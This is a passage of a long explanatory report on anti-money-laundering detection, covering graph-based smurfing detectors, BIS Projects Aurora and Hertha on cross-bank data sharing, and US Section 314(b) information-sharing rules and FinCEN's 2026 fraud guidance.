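FlowScope did no better than chance on the IBM data, but the test left it little room to do better. The researchers let it return three groups of at most thirty accounts each and scored every other account zero. Even if all ninety had been launderers, the other 2,200 or so launderers would have tied with the innocent accounts, limiting its ranking score to about 0.52.

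### Following the money and watching the clock

GARG-AML ignores the amounts and dates of payments, so a $1 payment counts the same as a $9,000 one. If B paid E in January and A paid B in March, B cannot have passed A's money on to E, but both payments still count towards the pattern.

Other methods use this information. FlowScope looks for intermediaries that pass on nearly everything they receive. In 2023, the Dutch research institute CWI and King's College London published a method for tracing a sum, such as £1 million, through all the combinations of smaller payments that might carry it. CWI says the software is more than three times as effective as earlier methods.

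*Smurf-Based Anti-money Laundering in Time-Evolving Transaction Networks* (Starnini, Tsourakakis and colleagues, 2021) uses real data, which most of this research lacks. The researchers searched six months of transfers at a large Italian bank, 184 million in all among 31 million accounts, for both smurfing shapes completed within a set number of days. Their search matches the recipient of one payment with the sender of a later one, which ordinary database software does quickly. It checked 36 versions of the gather-scatter shape in under a minute and a half, while a general pattern-matching program took over an hour to look for a single version.

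Much of that speed comes from filtering the data beforehand. They dropped payments below an undisclosed amount, accounts with more than fifty payers or recipients, and two-step routes that never crossed a border. For November 2020, this cut 18 million accounts to 21,000. These filters would also have removed A, B, C, D and E if they had all been in Italy, along with any smurf who kept the payments small enough. That seems a serious weakness in a smurfing detector, though the bank may have had good reasons to worry more about large foreign transfers.

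Some of the patterns Starnini and colleagues found were "U-turns", in which money left the bank's customers for an outside account, often abroad, and came back to other customers of the same bank. In the example, A and E would be customers of the bank, but none of the mules would. Starnini and colleagues say that ordinary rules can hardly detect such patterns, even though the bank has a record of every payment. They do not report how many of the patterns they found turned out to be laundering.

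Graph neural networks and competing methods have improved quickly on the IBM data. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of laundering found, and reaches 100 only if both are perfect. The best baseline of Altman and colleagues scored 63 on the smallest of the datasets with more laundering and 24 on the largest of those with less. *Amatriciana* (Di Gennaro, Panebianco and colleagues, 2025) reached 76 on a public dataset with a neural network that accounts for timing. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (Tariq and Hassani, 2026) raised the two IBM scores to 81 and 38.

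Their program ran on a laptop and used no neural network. It calculates how much of the money leaving or entering an account travels onward, and to how many accounts, over up to five steps. It passes these figures to a decision-tree model, which beat the leading neural network on five of the six IBM datasets. On the largest of the datasets with less laundering, it still found only 26% of the laundering transactions, though its scores imply that about 72% of its alerts were correct. These results are for transactions, so they can't be compared directly with GARG-AML's results for accounts. But they suggest that knowing the money's route matters more than using a neural network to analyse it.

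### Catching simulated criminals

Nearly all these results depend on simulated crime. Altman and colleagues argue that simulated data is better than real data in one way. A bank's records contain undetected laundering, so a model that flags it appears to have made a mistake, whereas every label in their simulated data is correct.

Tests on simulated data can only show that a detector finds the launderers the programmers imagined. A program that learns how simulated criminals choose their amounts may be learning about the simulator, which could partly explain why amounts helped GraphSAGE so much. The smaller dataset that Deprez and colleagues used spreads its accounts over 30,528 banks, half of which have four customers or fewer. Tariq, Kaja and Hassani (2026), in *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling*, call the number of accounts involved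 in laundering in the IBM data unrealistically high.

Altman and colleagues defend their simulated data by noting that smurfing patterns make up about one transaction in 21,000 both in one of their datasets and in the Italian bank's. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Italian figure counts unconfirmed suspicious patterns left after filters had removed most of the network, while the simulated figure counts known laundering in unfiltered data.

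There are alternatives to the IBM data, but each has its own problem. Tariq and colleagues tested a method on 385,100 real accounts from Libra Internet Bank, and the 1% it ranked highest included 79% of the accounts with alerts. But an alert is only a suspicion, so this result doesn't show that the method catches launderers. *A Synthetic Data Set to Benchmark AML Methods* (2024) presents simulated data modelled on the records of Spar Nord, the Danish bank where Jensen and colleagues looked for smurfs, and reports that performance on it can carry over to the real world. The IBM data needs the same kind of check. *AMLgentex* (2025) notes that the IBM simulator is not public, so outsiders cannot change its assumptions and see which results still hold. Researchers still use the IBM datasets, for example in *BlazingAML* (2026), which speeds up the search for scatter-gather patterns, and in *Explainable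 and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026).

### Payroll

Legitimate payments can form a scatter-gather pattern, as when an employer pays its staff and many of them pay the same landlord or supermarket. Any company that collects money from its customers and uses it to pay its staff creates a gather-scatter pattern.

GARG-AML's formula can give such people the maximum score of 1. This happens, for example, when a worker's account has only ever received wages from one employer, who also pays all the worker's colleagues, and the colleagues don't pay one another. The block that should be full is then full, and the others are empty. Workers like this may be part of the reason that, in the smaller IBM dataset, only about 0.6% of the accounts with an undirected score above 0.5 were launderers' accounts, compared with 0.4% of all accounts.

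Most people's spending is more varied, which lowers the score. Suppose A is a small firm and B, C and D are its employees, who all rent from E. Each employee also pays four shops that the other two never use. The second step now has 13 accounts, and 15 of the 39 possible links between the groups exist, so A's score falls from 1 to 0.38. The lower score protects the firm from a false alarm, but A would also score 0.38 if it were a launderer and B, C and D were recruited students with the same shopping habits. No adjustment to the formula could separate the two cases, because the payments have the same shape.

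Amounts and timing might distinguish mules from employees, because mules pass money on faster and more completely than employees spend their wages. Tariq and Hassani partly account for this in the strength of each link, which is the payment's share of everything the sender paid out plus its share of everything the recipient took in. If a mule sends her whole $5,000 to a company with an income of $10 million, the payment is a tiny part of the company's income but all of the mule's spending, so the link stays strong. A launderer therefore cannot hide the connection simply by routing the money through a busy account, though using a mule with a large income of her own would weaken the link.

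### Launderers who change the shape

A launderer who knows about the score can lower it by adding another layer of mules. If B, C and D each pay a different second mule, and those second mules pay E, only three of the nine possible links between A's two groups exist, and A's score falls from 1 to 1/3.

Deprez and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that extra layers are unattractive because each adds fees and gives more people a chance to steal the money. The fees look like a weak deterrent if they are close to the 3% of 1985. Trust is probably the bigger obstacle, since the launderer must find three more people who won't steal the money. Changing the shape of a network is still harder than keeping payments under a known threshold, which only requires dividing the money into smaller amounts and making more trips to the bank.

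Researchers disagree about how much of their work to reveal. Starnini and colleagues withheld their thresholds, Tariq and colleagues left out the rules that banks use to pick suspicious transactions, and Altman and colleagues kept their simulator private so that launderers could not practise on it. GARG-AML is available as free software, so banks and other researchers can check it, but so can launderers. A bank could look for longer routes by following payments for up to five steps, as Tariq and Hassani do, though each extra step also brings in more employers, landlords and supermarkets.

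## Projects Aurora and Hertha: measuring what a view across banks adds

Pooling banks' records would reveal the pattern in the GARG-AML example even if A, E and the three mules all used different banks. The innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, ran two experiments to measure how much more laundering a view across banks would uncover. The hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) compared what detectors could find with payments from one bank, one country and six countries. In Project Hertha, the hub and the Bank of England measured how much the operator of a payment system could add to banks' own monitoring.

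### Aurora's six simulated countries

Legal and privacy rules often prevent banks from sharing detailed records, according to *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The Aurora team therefore simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses in six countries, with accounts at 29 institutions. They first mapped who dealt with whom, such as employers and their staff or shops and their customers. They then used a simulator to generate each day's payments, setting who paid whom, how much and by what method. The team checked the results against real payment statistics.

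They planted two kinds of laundering among these payments. In complex layering, money from one account spreads through several layers of accounts in different countries, then comes together in a final account. The sum shrinks a little at each layer because the mules take a cut. The smurfing schemes begin with cash deposits below the reporting threshold, then move the money through one or more layers. No scheme lasted longer than 14 days.

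The researchers tried five methods. One was a set of fixed rules like those many banks use. Three were models trained on labelled examples of laundering: logistic regression, which adds up weighted warning signs; an ordinary neural network, which can learn combinations of signs; and a graph neural network, which also uses the pattern of payments around an account. The fifth, an isolation forest, flags unusual behaviour without labelled examples.

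With only one bank's payments, the rules found at most 25% of the launderers, and the machine learning models found more than twice as many. The graph neural network improved most when given payments from more banks, and it found about 80% of the launderers with payments from all six countries. Logistic regression and the isolation forest improved only slightly, which the researchers attribute mainly to not having tuned each model separately.

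False positives also fell. For every 100 that the rules produced at separate banks, most of the models trained on examples produced about 60 using the same records and about 25 using a whole country's payments. Some improved further using payments from all six countries.

The hub advertises Aurora as finding up to three times as many launderers, but much of that gain comes from replacing the rules with a better model. A bank could do this on its own and go from finding 25% of launderers to more than 50%. The view across banks then adds less than 30 percentage points. It also removes more than half of the remaining false positives and shows how the suspects are connected, so an investigator who would have found one mule can also find the people she works with.

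### Sharing a model without sharing payments

Banks may not be able to pool their records even if they want to, so the Aurora team also tested ways of analysing data jointly while protecting it. One is federated learning, which trains a shared model while each bank keeps its own data. A coordinator sends every bank the same model. Each bank trains it on its own payments and returns the adjusted settings. The coordinator averages these, sends out the improved model and repeats the process.

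A bank that has never had a certain kind of mule network among its customers can thus benefit from another bank's experience, but it still applies the model only to its own payments. In the $90,000 example, all five banks would have a better detector, and each would still have records of only $18,000.

Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, tried federated learning with 13 financial institutions in 2025. The shared model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. That experiment also used artificial data, ten million transactions in all.

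### Encrypted identifiers

Another approach is to pool the payments but replace each account number with a code. If every bank uses the same method, an account gets the same code everywhere, and an analyst can follow money from A through the mules to E without learning who holds the accounts. When the coded payments suggest laundering, the bank that holds the account can look up the customer.

Some systems produce the codes by hashing, a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. Hashing alone is weak protection for account numbers, because there are so few that someone could hash every possible number and compare the results. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this unless the key leaks.

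The Aurora team had hoped to use homomorphic encryption for all the payment data, which would let a computer calculate with the data without decrypting it. The encrypted files were too large to process, even with 70 gigabytes of memory, so the team encrypted the account identifiers and added random noise to the payment data instead. The table shows the best results for the four arrangements the team tested.

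| What the banks share | Launderers found | False positives, compared with rules at one bank |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data within each country | about 60% | nearly 80% fewer |
| Protected data within each country, and a model between countries | about 70% | over 75% fewer |
| Protected data across all six countries | about 75% | 80% fewer |
| Only a model | slightly under 70% | 40% fewer |

Protecting the data seems to have lowered detection by about five percentage points, since the graph neural network found about 80% with unprotected data from all six countries.

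Sharing only a model found more launderers than pooling data within each country (70% against 60%), but it also produced far more false positives. A detector that raises more alerts will usually find more launderers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 40% reduction in false positives is no better than what trained models achieved at a single bank, which makes sense if federated learning improves the detector but leaves the bank's view unchanged. The detection figures are also rough. According to the project's own summary, both arrangements that share a model found about twice as many launderers as the rules did, which would be closer to 50% than 70%.

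### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Secure multi-party computation lets banks calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. The Aurora team did not test it. Suppose three banks have received $9,000, $7,000 and $8,000 in cash from customers with the same telephone number. Each bank splits its figure into three random parts that add up to that figure, and sends one part to each of three computers.

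| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 31,000 | −45,000 | 23,000 | 9,000 |
| Bank 2 | −12,000 | 40,000 | −21,000 | 7,000 |
| Bank 3 | 5,000 | 17,000 | −14,000 | 8,000 |
| Sum | 24,000 | 12,000 | −12,000 | 24,000 |

Each computer adds up its own column and releases only the sum. Together, the three sums come to $24,000, well over the reporting threshold, and no computer has received enough information to work out what any one bank took in. Real systems use far larger random numbers, and calculations more complicated than a sum take much more computation. The banks still need an aggregation key, here the telephone number, to know which deposits to add. If the three couriers had used different telephone numbers, the method would still have protected everyone's privacy, but it would not have linked the deposits.

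### What a payment system can see

BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, published in June 2025, instead uses the operator of an electronic payment system, which already has payments between customers of many banks. The operator can follow A's money to the mules and on to E even if all five use different banks. But it knows only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a code for the sender and the recipient. It has no record of cash deposits or of payments made through other systems, and it doesn't know whether an account belongs to a student or a surgeon. Each bank has all this information, but only for its own customers.

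The simulated data was larger than Aurora's, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions over a year. The team modelled it on the United Kingdom and added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types. About 1% of accounts were illicit. Every detector flagged the riskiest 1%, so there were about as many alerts as illicit accounts. The results below are scaled to 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are illicit.

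| Who looks | Illicit accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 440 | 560 |
| Payment system alone | 390 | 610 |
| Banks using the payment system's risk scores | 490 | 510 |

The payment system did worse than the banks despite its wider view, because it had so little data on each account. Together, the banks and the payment system found 50 more illicit accounts than the banks alone, or about 12% more, and flagged 50 fewer innocent ones. The hub calls this a "material, but small improvement".

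Hertha is probably the better guide to what a wider view adds. The banks and the payment system used the same kind of model and raised the same number of alerts, so neither a better method nor a looser threshold can explain the gain. However, the banks received only a risk score for each account, and pooling the payments themselves might have helped more. Hertha also included only eight banks, and in a country with hundreds, launderers could divide a scheme among more banks so that each would see less of it.

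The benefit depended on how the banks used the scores. Relying on the payment system's score alone would have been worse than ignoring it. Taking the higher of the two scores helped somewhat, but feeding the payment system's score into the bank's own model worked much better, because the model learned from past cases when that score was reliable.

The wider view helped most with schemes that spread money over many accounts at different banks, such as gather-scatter, "fan-out" (one account pays many) and "fan-in" (many accounts pay one). For some schemes, detection accuracy doubled. The payment system was much less useful for schemes that involved few accounts and mixed transfers with cash. David's deposits at TD were mostly cash, so a payment system would have recorded his money only after it left as a transfer.

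### Patterns missing from the training data

The Hertha team trained the models on seven of the ten types of laundering and held back three to test the models on unfamiliar types. On those three, the banks found 33% of illicit accounts, the payment system found 31%, and the two together found 41%. That is a gain of 26%, compared with 9% on the familiar types.

This is encouraging because criminals change their methods, but the three types were not entirely new. One had the same "stack" shape as a type in the training data and shared three warning signs with other types: dealings with risky countries, a new account whose behaviour changes abruptly, and money that moves on quickly. The other two also reused some signs, such as large cash deposits. A model could therefore recognise familiar features in a new combination. A launderer who avoided those features would be a harder test.

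Examples of past laundering mattered much more than the view across banks did. Without such examples, the payment system found 5% of the illicit accounts of unfamiliar types and 8% of those of familiar types, and more than 90% of its alerts were wrong. To do better, an operator would need banks to report which alerts were correct. That raises legal questions, including how to keep suspects from finding out that a bank is investigating them.

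### How much banks need to share

A bank already records every payment between its own customers and other banks' customers. In *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*, Losavio, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) tested how much these records help a bank detect laundering. They used the smaller of the IBM datasets on which GARG-AML was tested, and divided its banks into 4 to 32 groups that shared a model but not their payment data.

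Most of the benefit came from using these records fully. When each group estimated what an outside account was like from its own dealings with that account, the F1 score typically rose by 27.5 points compared with ignoring payments between groups. Going from 4 groups to 32 reduced the visible share of an outside account's activity from 37% to 25%, but lowered the F1 score by only 0.8 and 2.8 points for the two models with reported figures.

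Sharing two more numbers, the counts of payments each outside account had made and received, helped consistently. The results often matched those of a model trained on everybody's data. Sharing a full description of each account helped only sometimes, and in separate tests the noise needed to protect the description removed the gain. The counts remained useful even with strong protection.

If this holds for real banks, they could get much of the value of pooling while intruding far less on customers' privacy. But the dataset has more than 30,000 banks, so even when they were split into 32 groups, each group had about 950 on average. A real bank working alone would have data on a much smaller part of the network. Losavio and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested the approach at real banks.

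### Alipay and E-Commerce Bank

One test did use real records from two institutions, the Chinese payment service Alipay and E-Commerce Bank. *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 300 million transactions among over 200 million accounts.

They looked for scatter-gather schemes that begin at one institution and end at the other. Suppose A and the mules use Alipay and E uses the bank. Alipay traces A's money forward until it leaves Alipay, which gives a list of the mules' payments to E. The bank traces E's money backward and gets the same list. The match suggests that A and E are the two ends of one scheme, a connection neither institution could have made alone.

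The institutions can compare lists without exchanging them. Each reduces every list to short codes by hashing, in such a way that similar lists are likely to produce the same code. For a single hash, the chance of a match equals

payments on both lists / payments on either list.

If the lists contain ten different payments in total and share eight of them, the chance is 80%. Alipay then packs its codes into a Bloom filter, a compact table that shows whether a code is definitely absent or possibly present. The bank checks its own codes against the table and tells Alipay about any match, so each institution can identify the account at its own end.

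Tian and colleagues report that the method found laundering groups in the real data, and that real groups were much more intricate than a textbook scatter-gather, combining several shapes, including fans and cycles. This is a reason for caution about Aurora and Hertha, whose designers planted patterns from a list. The method discards lists shorter than a minimum of four to seven payments, depending on the experiment, so it would have missed a scheme with only three mules. It also compares only two institutions at a time, so a launderer could evade it by routing the money through a third.

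An earlier British trial by three banks covered about 200,000 accounts and identified possible laundering networks, according to *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024).

### Launderers who respond

The simulated launderers in Aurora and Hertha never learned that they were being monitored. The Aurora team assumed that laundering patterns stay the same over time, all institutions record payments in the same way and no data is missing. Real launderers could adapt by waiting more than 14 days between steps or sending part of the money through a second payment system. Both methods have drawbacks for launderers, as earlier forms of splitting did, but if a published detector covered only one payment system, they would know to use another.

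Some schemes would remain hidden even from someone who could see every payment in the world. In cuckoo smurfing, no payment connects the father's rupiah in Jakarta with the cash in his daughter's account in Sydney, so an investigator would need the remitter's instructions to the syndicate to link the two.

Investigators also have to check the alerts, and in Hertha about half of the flagged accounts were innocent even when banks and the payment system worked together. The operator can reduce the share of false alerts by flagging fewer accounts. When the payment system flagged only the riskiest 500 accounts, 5% of its alerts were wrong, but when it flagged enough to catch 51% of the illicit accounts, 73% were wrong. Many real banks do worse, with up to 95% false alerts by some estimates, so such a system might save their investigators time. But it would have done little for a bank like TD,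 which was not acting on the warnings it already had.

### Mostly still trials in late 2026

The BIS hub started a second phase of Aurora in July 2025 and plans real-world trials that could grow into a pilot. It asked for case studies and held a workshop in Stockholm that October, according to its *Project Aurora* web page, but has not published results there. Hertha's project page lists the work as ongoing and the Central Bank of Chile as a partner. Fintech News Singapore reports that Swift plans to bring in more institutions before a second phase of its own experiments.

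Commercial developers are at a similar stage. The German company Spotixx and the Dutch company Roseman Labs have a joint platform on which banks can analyse suspicious patterns by secure multi-party computation. On 1 October 2026 they began a two-year project to develop it further, with public funding, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Spotixx und Roseman Labs bauen bankenübergreifende Betrugserkennung aus* (2026). They hope the platform will let banks block suspicious accounts at several institutions and clear more innocent customers.

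Five banks in Singapore have begun pooling real transactions so that AI can look for scams that a single bank might miss, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). In the trial, announced in May, the banks supplied past transactions with hashed identifiers, and the organisers will delete the data when the trial ends, according to the central bank's statement on Mondo Visione. A study of a permanent shared system is due to start in 2027. National law determines whether banks may pool such data, and in the Netherlands it proved a bigger obstacle than the technology.

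## Section 314(b): how United States banks may share suspicions

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001, gives American banks a legal way to discuss suspicious customers with one another. Its safe harbour protects them from liability if they meet certain conditions. A bank can telephone another bank and ask, without encryption or a shared platform. Under section 314(a), the requests come from the government instead. FinCEN sends banks the names of suspects, and the banks must search their records and report any match within two weeks, according to *FinCEN's 314 Information Sharing Programs Are Useful But Need FinCEN's Attention* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Department's inspector general.

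### What a bank must do before it shares

The regulation, eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, allows information sharing by any institution that must run an anti-laundering programme, including casinos, insurers and stockbrokers as well as banks. The institution must first send FinCEN a notice that it intends to share. The notice lasts one year, after which the institution must file another.

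Before a bank shares anything, it must take reasonable steps to check that the other institution has also filed a notice. It can look at FinCEN's list of participants or ask the other institution directly.

The recipient may use the information only to identify and report laundering or terrorism, to decide whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction, or to comply with the anti-laundering rules. It must keep the information secure and confidential.

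If a bank does all this, the safe harbour protects it from liability to the customer for sharing the information and for not telling her that it did so. A bank that skips a step can lose this protection.

FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020) explains that a bank may share information if it has a reasonable basis to believe that an activity *may* involve laundering or terrorism, even if it hasn't yet decided whether the activity is suspicious. A bank that comes to suspect laundering because of what another bank told it must file a SAR.

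### A customer who pays three strangers

Suppose Daniel opened an account at bank A two months ago. On Monday he receives $24,600, and within an hour he sends $8,000 each to Ruth, Omar and Lena, none of whom he has paid before. Ruth and Omar have accounts at bank B, and Lena has one at bank C. Daniel may be starting a scatter-gather scheme, or he may be paying for a wedding. Bank A can't tell which, because its records don't show what happens to the money after the three payments.

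Bank A finds Bank B on FinCEN's list and sends it a request. Bank A can name Daniel, describe the payments and ask when Ruth and Omar opened their accounts, whether they had dealt with Daniel before, and what they did with the $16,000. Pavlock, an analyst at the compliance firm AML RightSource, advises banks to fit their questions to the case and to take care when sending them, because a request often contains a customer's Social Security number and account number.

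Bank B might reply that Ruth and Omar opened their accounts in the same week with the same telephone number, and that each sent $7,800 to the same company at bank D that afternoon. Before the exchange, bank A had records of three payments and bank B had records of four, with two payments appearing in both. Together they have records of five. If Lena also paid the company, hers is the only payment they don't have a record of.

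Bank B might instead reply that Ruth has run a catering business for twelve years and Omar is a photographer. Bank A could then drop the matter, and Daniel would never know that anyone had suspected him. FinCEN lists this as a benefit of sharing, since more information can show that no SAR is needed.

Bank B can also refuse to answer some or all of the questions. According to Pavlock, policies differ among institutions, and some institutions will not give even a general reason for concern about a customer.

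How much anyone learns about Lena depends on bank C.

| Bank C | What A learns about Lena | What C learns |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in full | Who she is and where the money went | A's suspicion of Daniel |
| Has registered but does not reply | Nothing | A's suspicion of Daniel |
| Has not registered | Nothing | Nothing |

Even an unanswered request has some use, because it gives C a reason to look at Lena's account. If C then suspects laundering, it must file a SAR whether or not it replies to A. But A cannot tell whether C found nothing wrong, has a backlog or never answers such requests. If C has not registered, A would lose the safe harbour by asking, and C may never have a reason to look.

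Bank A sent its request because Daniel's payments looked odd. In the $90,000 example, where ten couriers used five banks, none of the banks would have sent a request, since each received two unremarkable deposits. Section 314(b) helps banks follow up a suspicion one of them already has, but they would need to pool their records to find a pattern that nobody suspects.

### Keeping SARs secret

Bank B may not tell A that it filed a SAR on Ruth last month. If it hadn't filed one, it couldn't say that either, because the ban covers any information that would reveal "the existence or nonexistence of a SAR", according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026). But B may give A the facts behind the report, such as the payments and the shared telephone number.

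This secrecy helps keep suspects from finding out about a report. It also means A and B may each report the same payments to FinCEN without knowing that the other has, so an analyst there has to notice the connection.

Banks can avoid this by filing a joint SAR, a single report from two or more institutions. Banks that are considering or have filed one together may discuss it freely among themselves. A and B could trace the money from Daniel to the company at bank D in one report and include the details each holds about its own customers. They could invite C to join. If C did not join, they could still ask it about Lena but could not tell it about the report.

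### What FinCEN changed in June 2026

Consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, and they lost the most through bank payments, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*. Yet many banks were reluctant to discuss suspected fraud with each other because they weren't confident that Section 314(b), a law about laundering and terrorism, would protect them. On 12 June 2026, FinCEN replaced its 2020 fact sheet with a new one, in which it said the law protects banks that share these suspicions.

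| | December 2020 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Covered as a crime whose proceeds people may launder | Covered; suspecting fraud is enough |
| Identifying the proceeds of the crime | Not necessary | Not necessary |
| Sharing in real time | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Examples of data | Video footage, IP addresses | Also locations, device numbers, monitoring alerts and decisions to close accounts |
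| A known link to the recipient's customers | Not mentioned | Not necessary |

According to the U.S. Treasury, the new fact sheet also gives examples of warning signs that banks may share, including a newly added payee followed by a large transfer, several accounts with similar identifying details, and logins from places far apart.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this is new. *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the guidance as a significant broadening that leaves the law and regulations unchanged. Daniel Stipano, a former bank regulator now at Davis Polk, told American Banker that it was "largely consistent with FinCEN's prior interpretation".

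Stipano seems closer to the truth on fraud. FinCEN's 2009 guidance on the same question already gave mortgage fraud as an example of what banks could share. But NAFCU, the credit unions' trade association, told its members in *FinCEN issues new fact sheet on information sharing* that the 2020 version allowed them to share information about fraud only if they also suspected laundering or terrorism. A cautious compliance officer could reasonably have decided not to share suspicions of fraud alone.

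The change in the last row of the table may matter more in practice. OCC's *FinCEN Guidance on Voluntary Information Sharing* (2026), from the regulator of national banks, emphasises it. A bank can now warn any registered institution about Daniel without knowing whether he has ever been a customer there. If launderers move to banks with weaker checks, as they seem to have done with TD, a warning could reach those banks before the launderers do.

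The OCC and the Federal Reserve both issued their letters on 9 July. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance Clarifying Fraud-Related Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* (2026) describes FinCEN's action as a response to what the industry had told regulators about payments fraud, and repeats that participation is voluntary. In a third letter, the FDIC (2026) encouraged the institutions it supervises to take part.

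Banks may still feel some pressure to share. The law firm Sidley expects in *Beyond AML* that examiners may start asking whether a bank's sharing policy is too narrow or too slow. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026) leaves open whether examiners will expect banks to use the provision against fraud.

### From laundering to fraud

The statute covers "possible terrorist activity or money laundering" and doesn't mention fraud. Under criminal law, however, money laundering includes certain transactions with the proceeds of crimes on a long list that includes mail fraud, wire fraud and bank fraud. From this, FinCEN concludes that a bank that suspects fraud may share what it knows, even if it can't identify any proceeds.

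That conclusion is the weakest step, because committing fraud and laundering its proceeds are different acts. If a pensioner has sent $10,000 to a mule who is passing it on, the mule's bank has good reason to suspect laundering as the statute uses the word. If a fraudster is still trying to persuade her to send the money, there are no proceeds yet. That is the best time for her bank to phone the mule's bank, but it would be relying more heavily on FinCEN's interpretation if it did.

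FinCEN's interpretation is still plausible. The regulation requires only that a bank suspect that activity "may involve" possible laundering, and a fraudster who gets the pensioner's money will almost certainly try to move it. But the regulation grants protection only "to the full extent provided in subsection 314(b)", so a court that read the statute more narrowly could leave a bank exposed to liability.

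No court has ruled on the safe harbour, according to Stipano, and a later administration could rewrite the fact sheet. Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, accepts that guidance isn't binding like a law but thinks the agency's reasoning gives banks enough clarity to share. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, welcomed the guidance and then asked Congress to write a clear safe harbour into law. A law would be safer to rely on, especially for a bank about to spend money on real-time sharing systems.

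Daniel's case depends much less on this argument. He received money and immediately split it among strangers, so bank A could suspect laundering without deciding whether fraud had come first.

### How many institutions take part

More than 7,200 institutions had registered in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN's review of the year. About 4,500 of them were banks, credit unions and other deposit-takers, and 1,700 dealt in securities or futures.

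FinCEN's review does not give the number of institutions that could have registered. The nearest official figure is the 13,887 institutions in the compulsory 314(a) programme, which would put participation at about 52%. Treasury's inspector general made the same comparison for 2012 and got 18%. The rise is smaller than these percentages suggest, because the inspector general counted more than 22,000 institutions in 314(a), and the 7,200 registered institutions would be only 33% of that total.

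| Date | Registered institutions |
|---|---|
| December 2012 | about 4,000 |
| December 2015 | about 5,500 |
| End of 2019 | over 7,000 |
| End of 2020 | over 7,000 |
| Fiscal 2022 | over 7,600 |
| Fiscal 2025 | over 7,200 |

The later figures come from FinCEN's *Information Sharing Insights*, its successor for 2020, and Orrick's *FinCEN highlights use of BSA reporting data* (2023). Kenneth Blanco, FinCEN's director in 2020, hoped that year's fact sheet would raise participation. Five years later, participation had hardly changed. Legal uncertainty may therefore have been only part of the problem, and the 2026 fact sheet may not attract many new participants either.

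If banks A, B and C were picked at random from all institutions, the chance that all three had registered would be about 14% (0.52³). The true chance is probably higher, because large banks hold many of the accounts and have more staff for this work, but FinCEN breaks down its figures by type of institution, not by size.

Registration is also a poor measure of use. The accounting firm Wipfli reports in *Data shows that your FinCEN filing is paying off* that its auditors commonly find clients that have registered but never sent or received a request. In fiscal 2025, about 1,690 institutions mentioned 314(b) in a SAR, fewer than one in four of those registered.

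Those institutions mentioned 314(b) in more than 65,480 SARs, or about 1.4% of the 4.8 million filed. Wipfli put the share at 0.61% for fiscal 2022, so it has more than doubled while the number of members has fallen slightly. The members who share seem to be sharing more, unless they have become better at recording it. FinCEN encourages banks to mention 314(b) in their reports but doesn't require it, so the true share could be higher. But the sender and recipient of a request may each file a SAR that mentions it, which would count one exchange twice.

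Only about 80 of the reports concerned terrorism, the threat that prompted Congress to pass the act.

### Evidence of results

It is harder to say how much laundering the exchanges have stopped. *5 insightful fincen statements about collaboration through 314b information sharing* (2015), by the software company Verafin, quotes one of FinCEN's examples. A financial services company received a suspicious check from a client and asked the institution that had supposedly issued it. The institution replied that the routing number, which identifies the bank, was out of date and did not belong to the suspect. The company could not have confirmed this from its own records.

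That is a good example of what sharing can do, but it involved one check and two institutions. FinCEN's review for 2025 gives no figures for money recovered or people convicted through 314(b), but it reports that 14 of the 37 prosecutions nominated for its annual awards had used 314(a). The same count for 314(b) would be a useful start, although award nominees are not typical cases.

The most useful exchanges may also be missing from the figures. If Ruth turns out to be a caterer and bank A files nothing, nobody outside the two banks learns that the exchange helped.

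### Banks that do not answer

In the three-bank example, A gets most of the benefit from B's reply while B does the work and takes the legal risk. *Breaking Down Barriers*, by the research firm Datos Insights, suggests that some institutions don't treat sharing as a priority because it isn't mandatory. The regulation sets no deadline for a reply and no penalty for ignoring a request.

B does benefit from the exchange, since it learns that two of its customers may be mules. It will also want answers when it has questions of its own. A rule like Britain's, which makes the mule's bank pay half of a fraud victim's loss, would give B a stronger reason to reply.

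Congress could require banks to answer each other's requests, but the volume might become a problem. If banks sent requests to two others for every SAR they file now, they would send about 9.6 million requests a year, and many would get a hurried reply. Requiring answers only in urgent cases, or for payments above a certain size, seems more workable.

Speed is a problem even for willing banks. Mules often pass money on within an hour, so a reply on Thursday comes too late to stop the money Daniel moved on Monday. FinCEN now allows banks to share in real time, but bank B may not have anyone on duty to answer. Sidley advises banks to check whether their fraud and anti-laundering teams can hand cases to each other quickly enough, which suggests that some of the delay occurs before a bank sends a request. A late answer can still help bank A decide what to do about Daniel's account and help investigators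 trace the money.

The safe harbour also offers little protection for sharing across borders, because it covers a foreign bank only if American law requires that bank to run an anti-laundering programme. FinCEN separately encouraged cross-border sharing in September 2025, and Clyde & Co notes that US law does not forbid banks from sharing the underlying facts abroad. Banks that did so would lack the safe harbour's protection and would have to comply with the other country's privacy law. This gap is serious when a scheme leaves records in several countries, as the Chinese networks' mirror transactions do.

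### Customers who never find out

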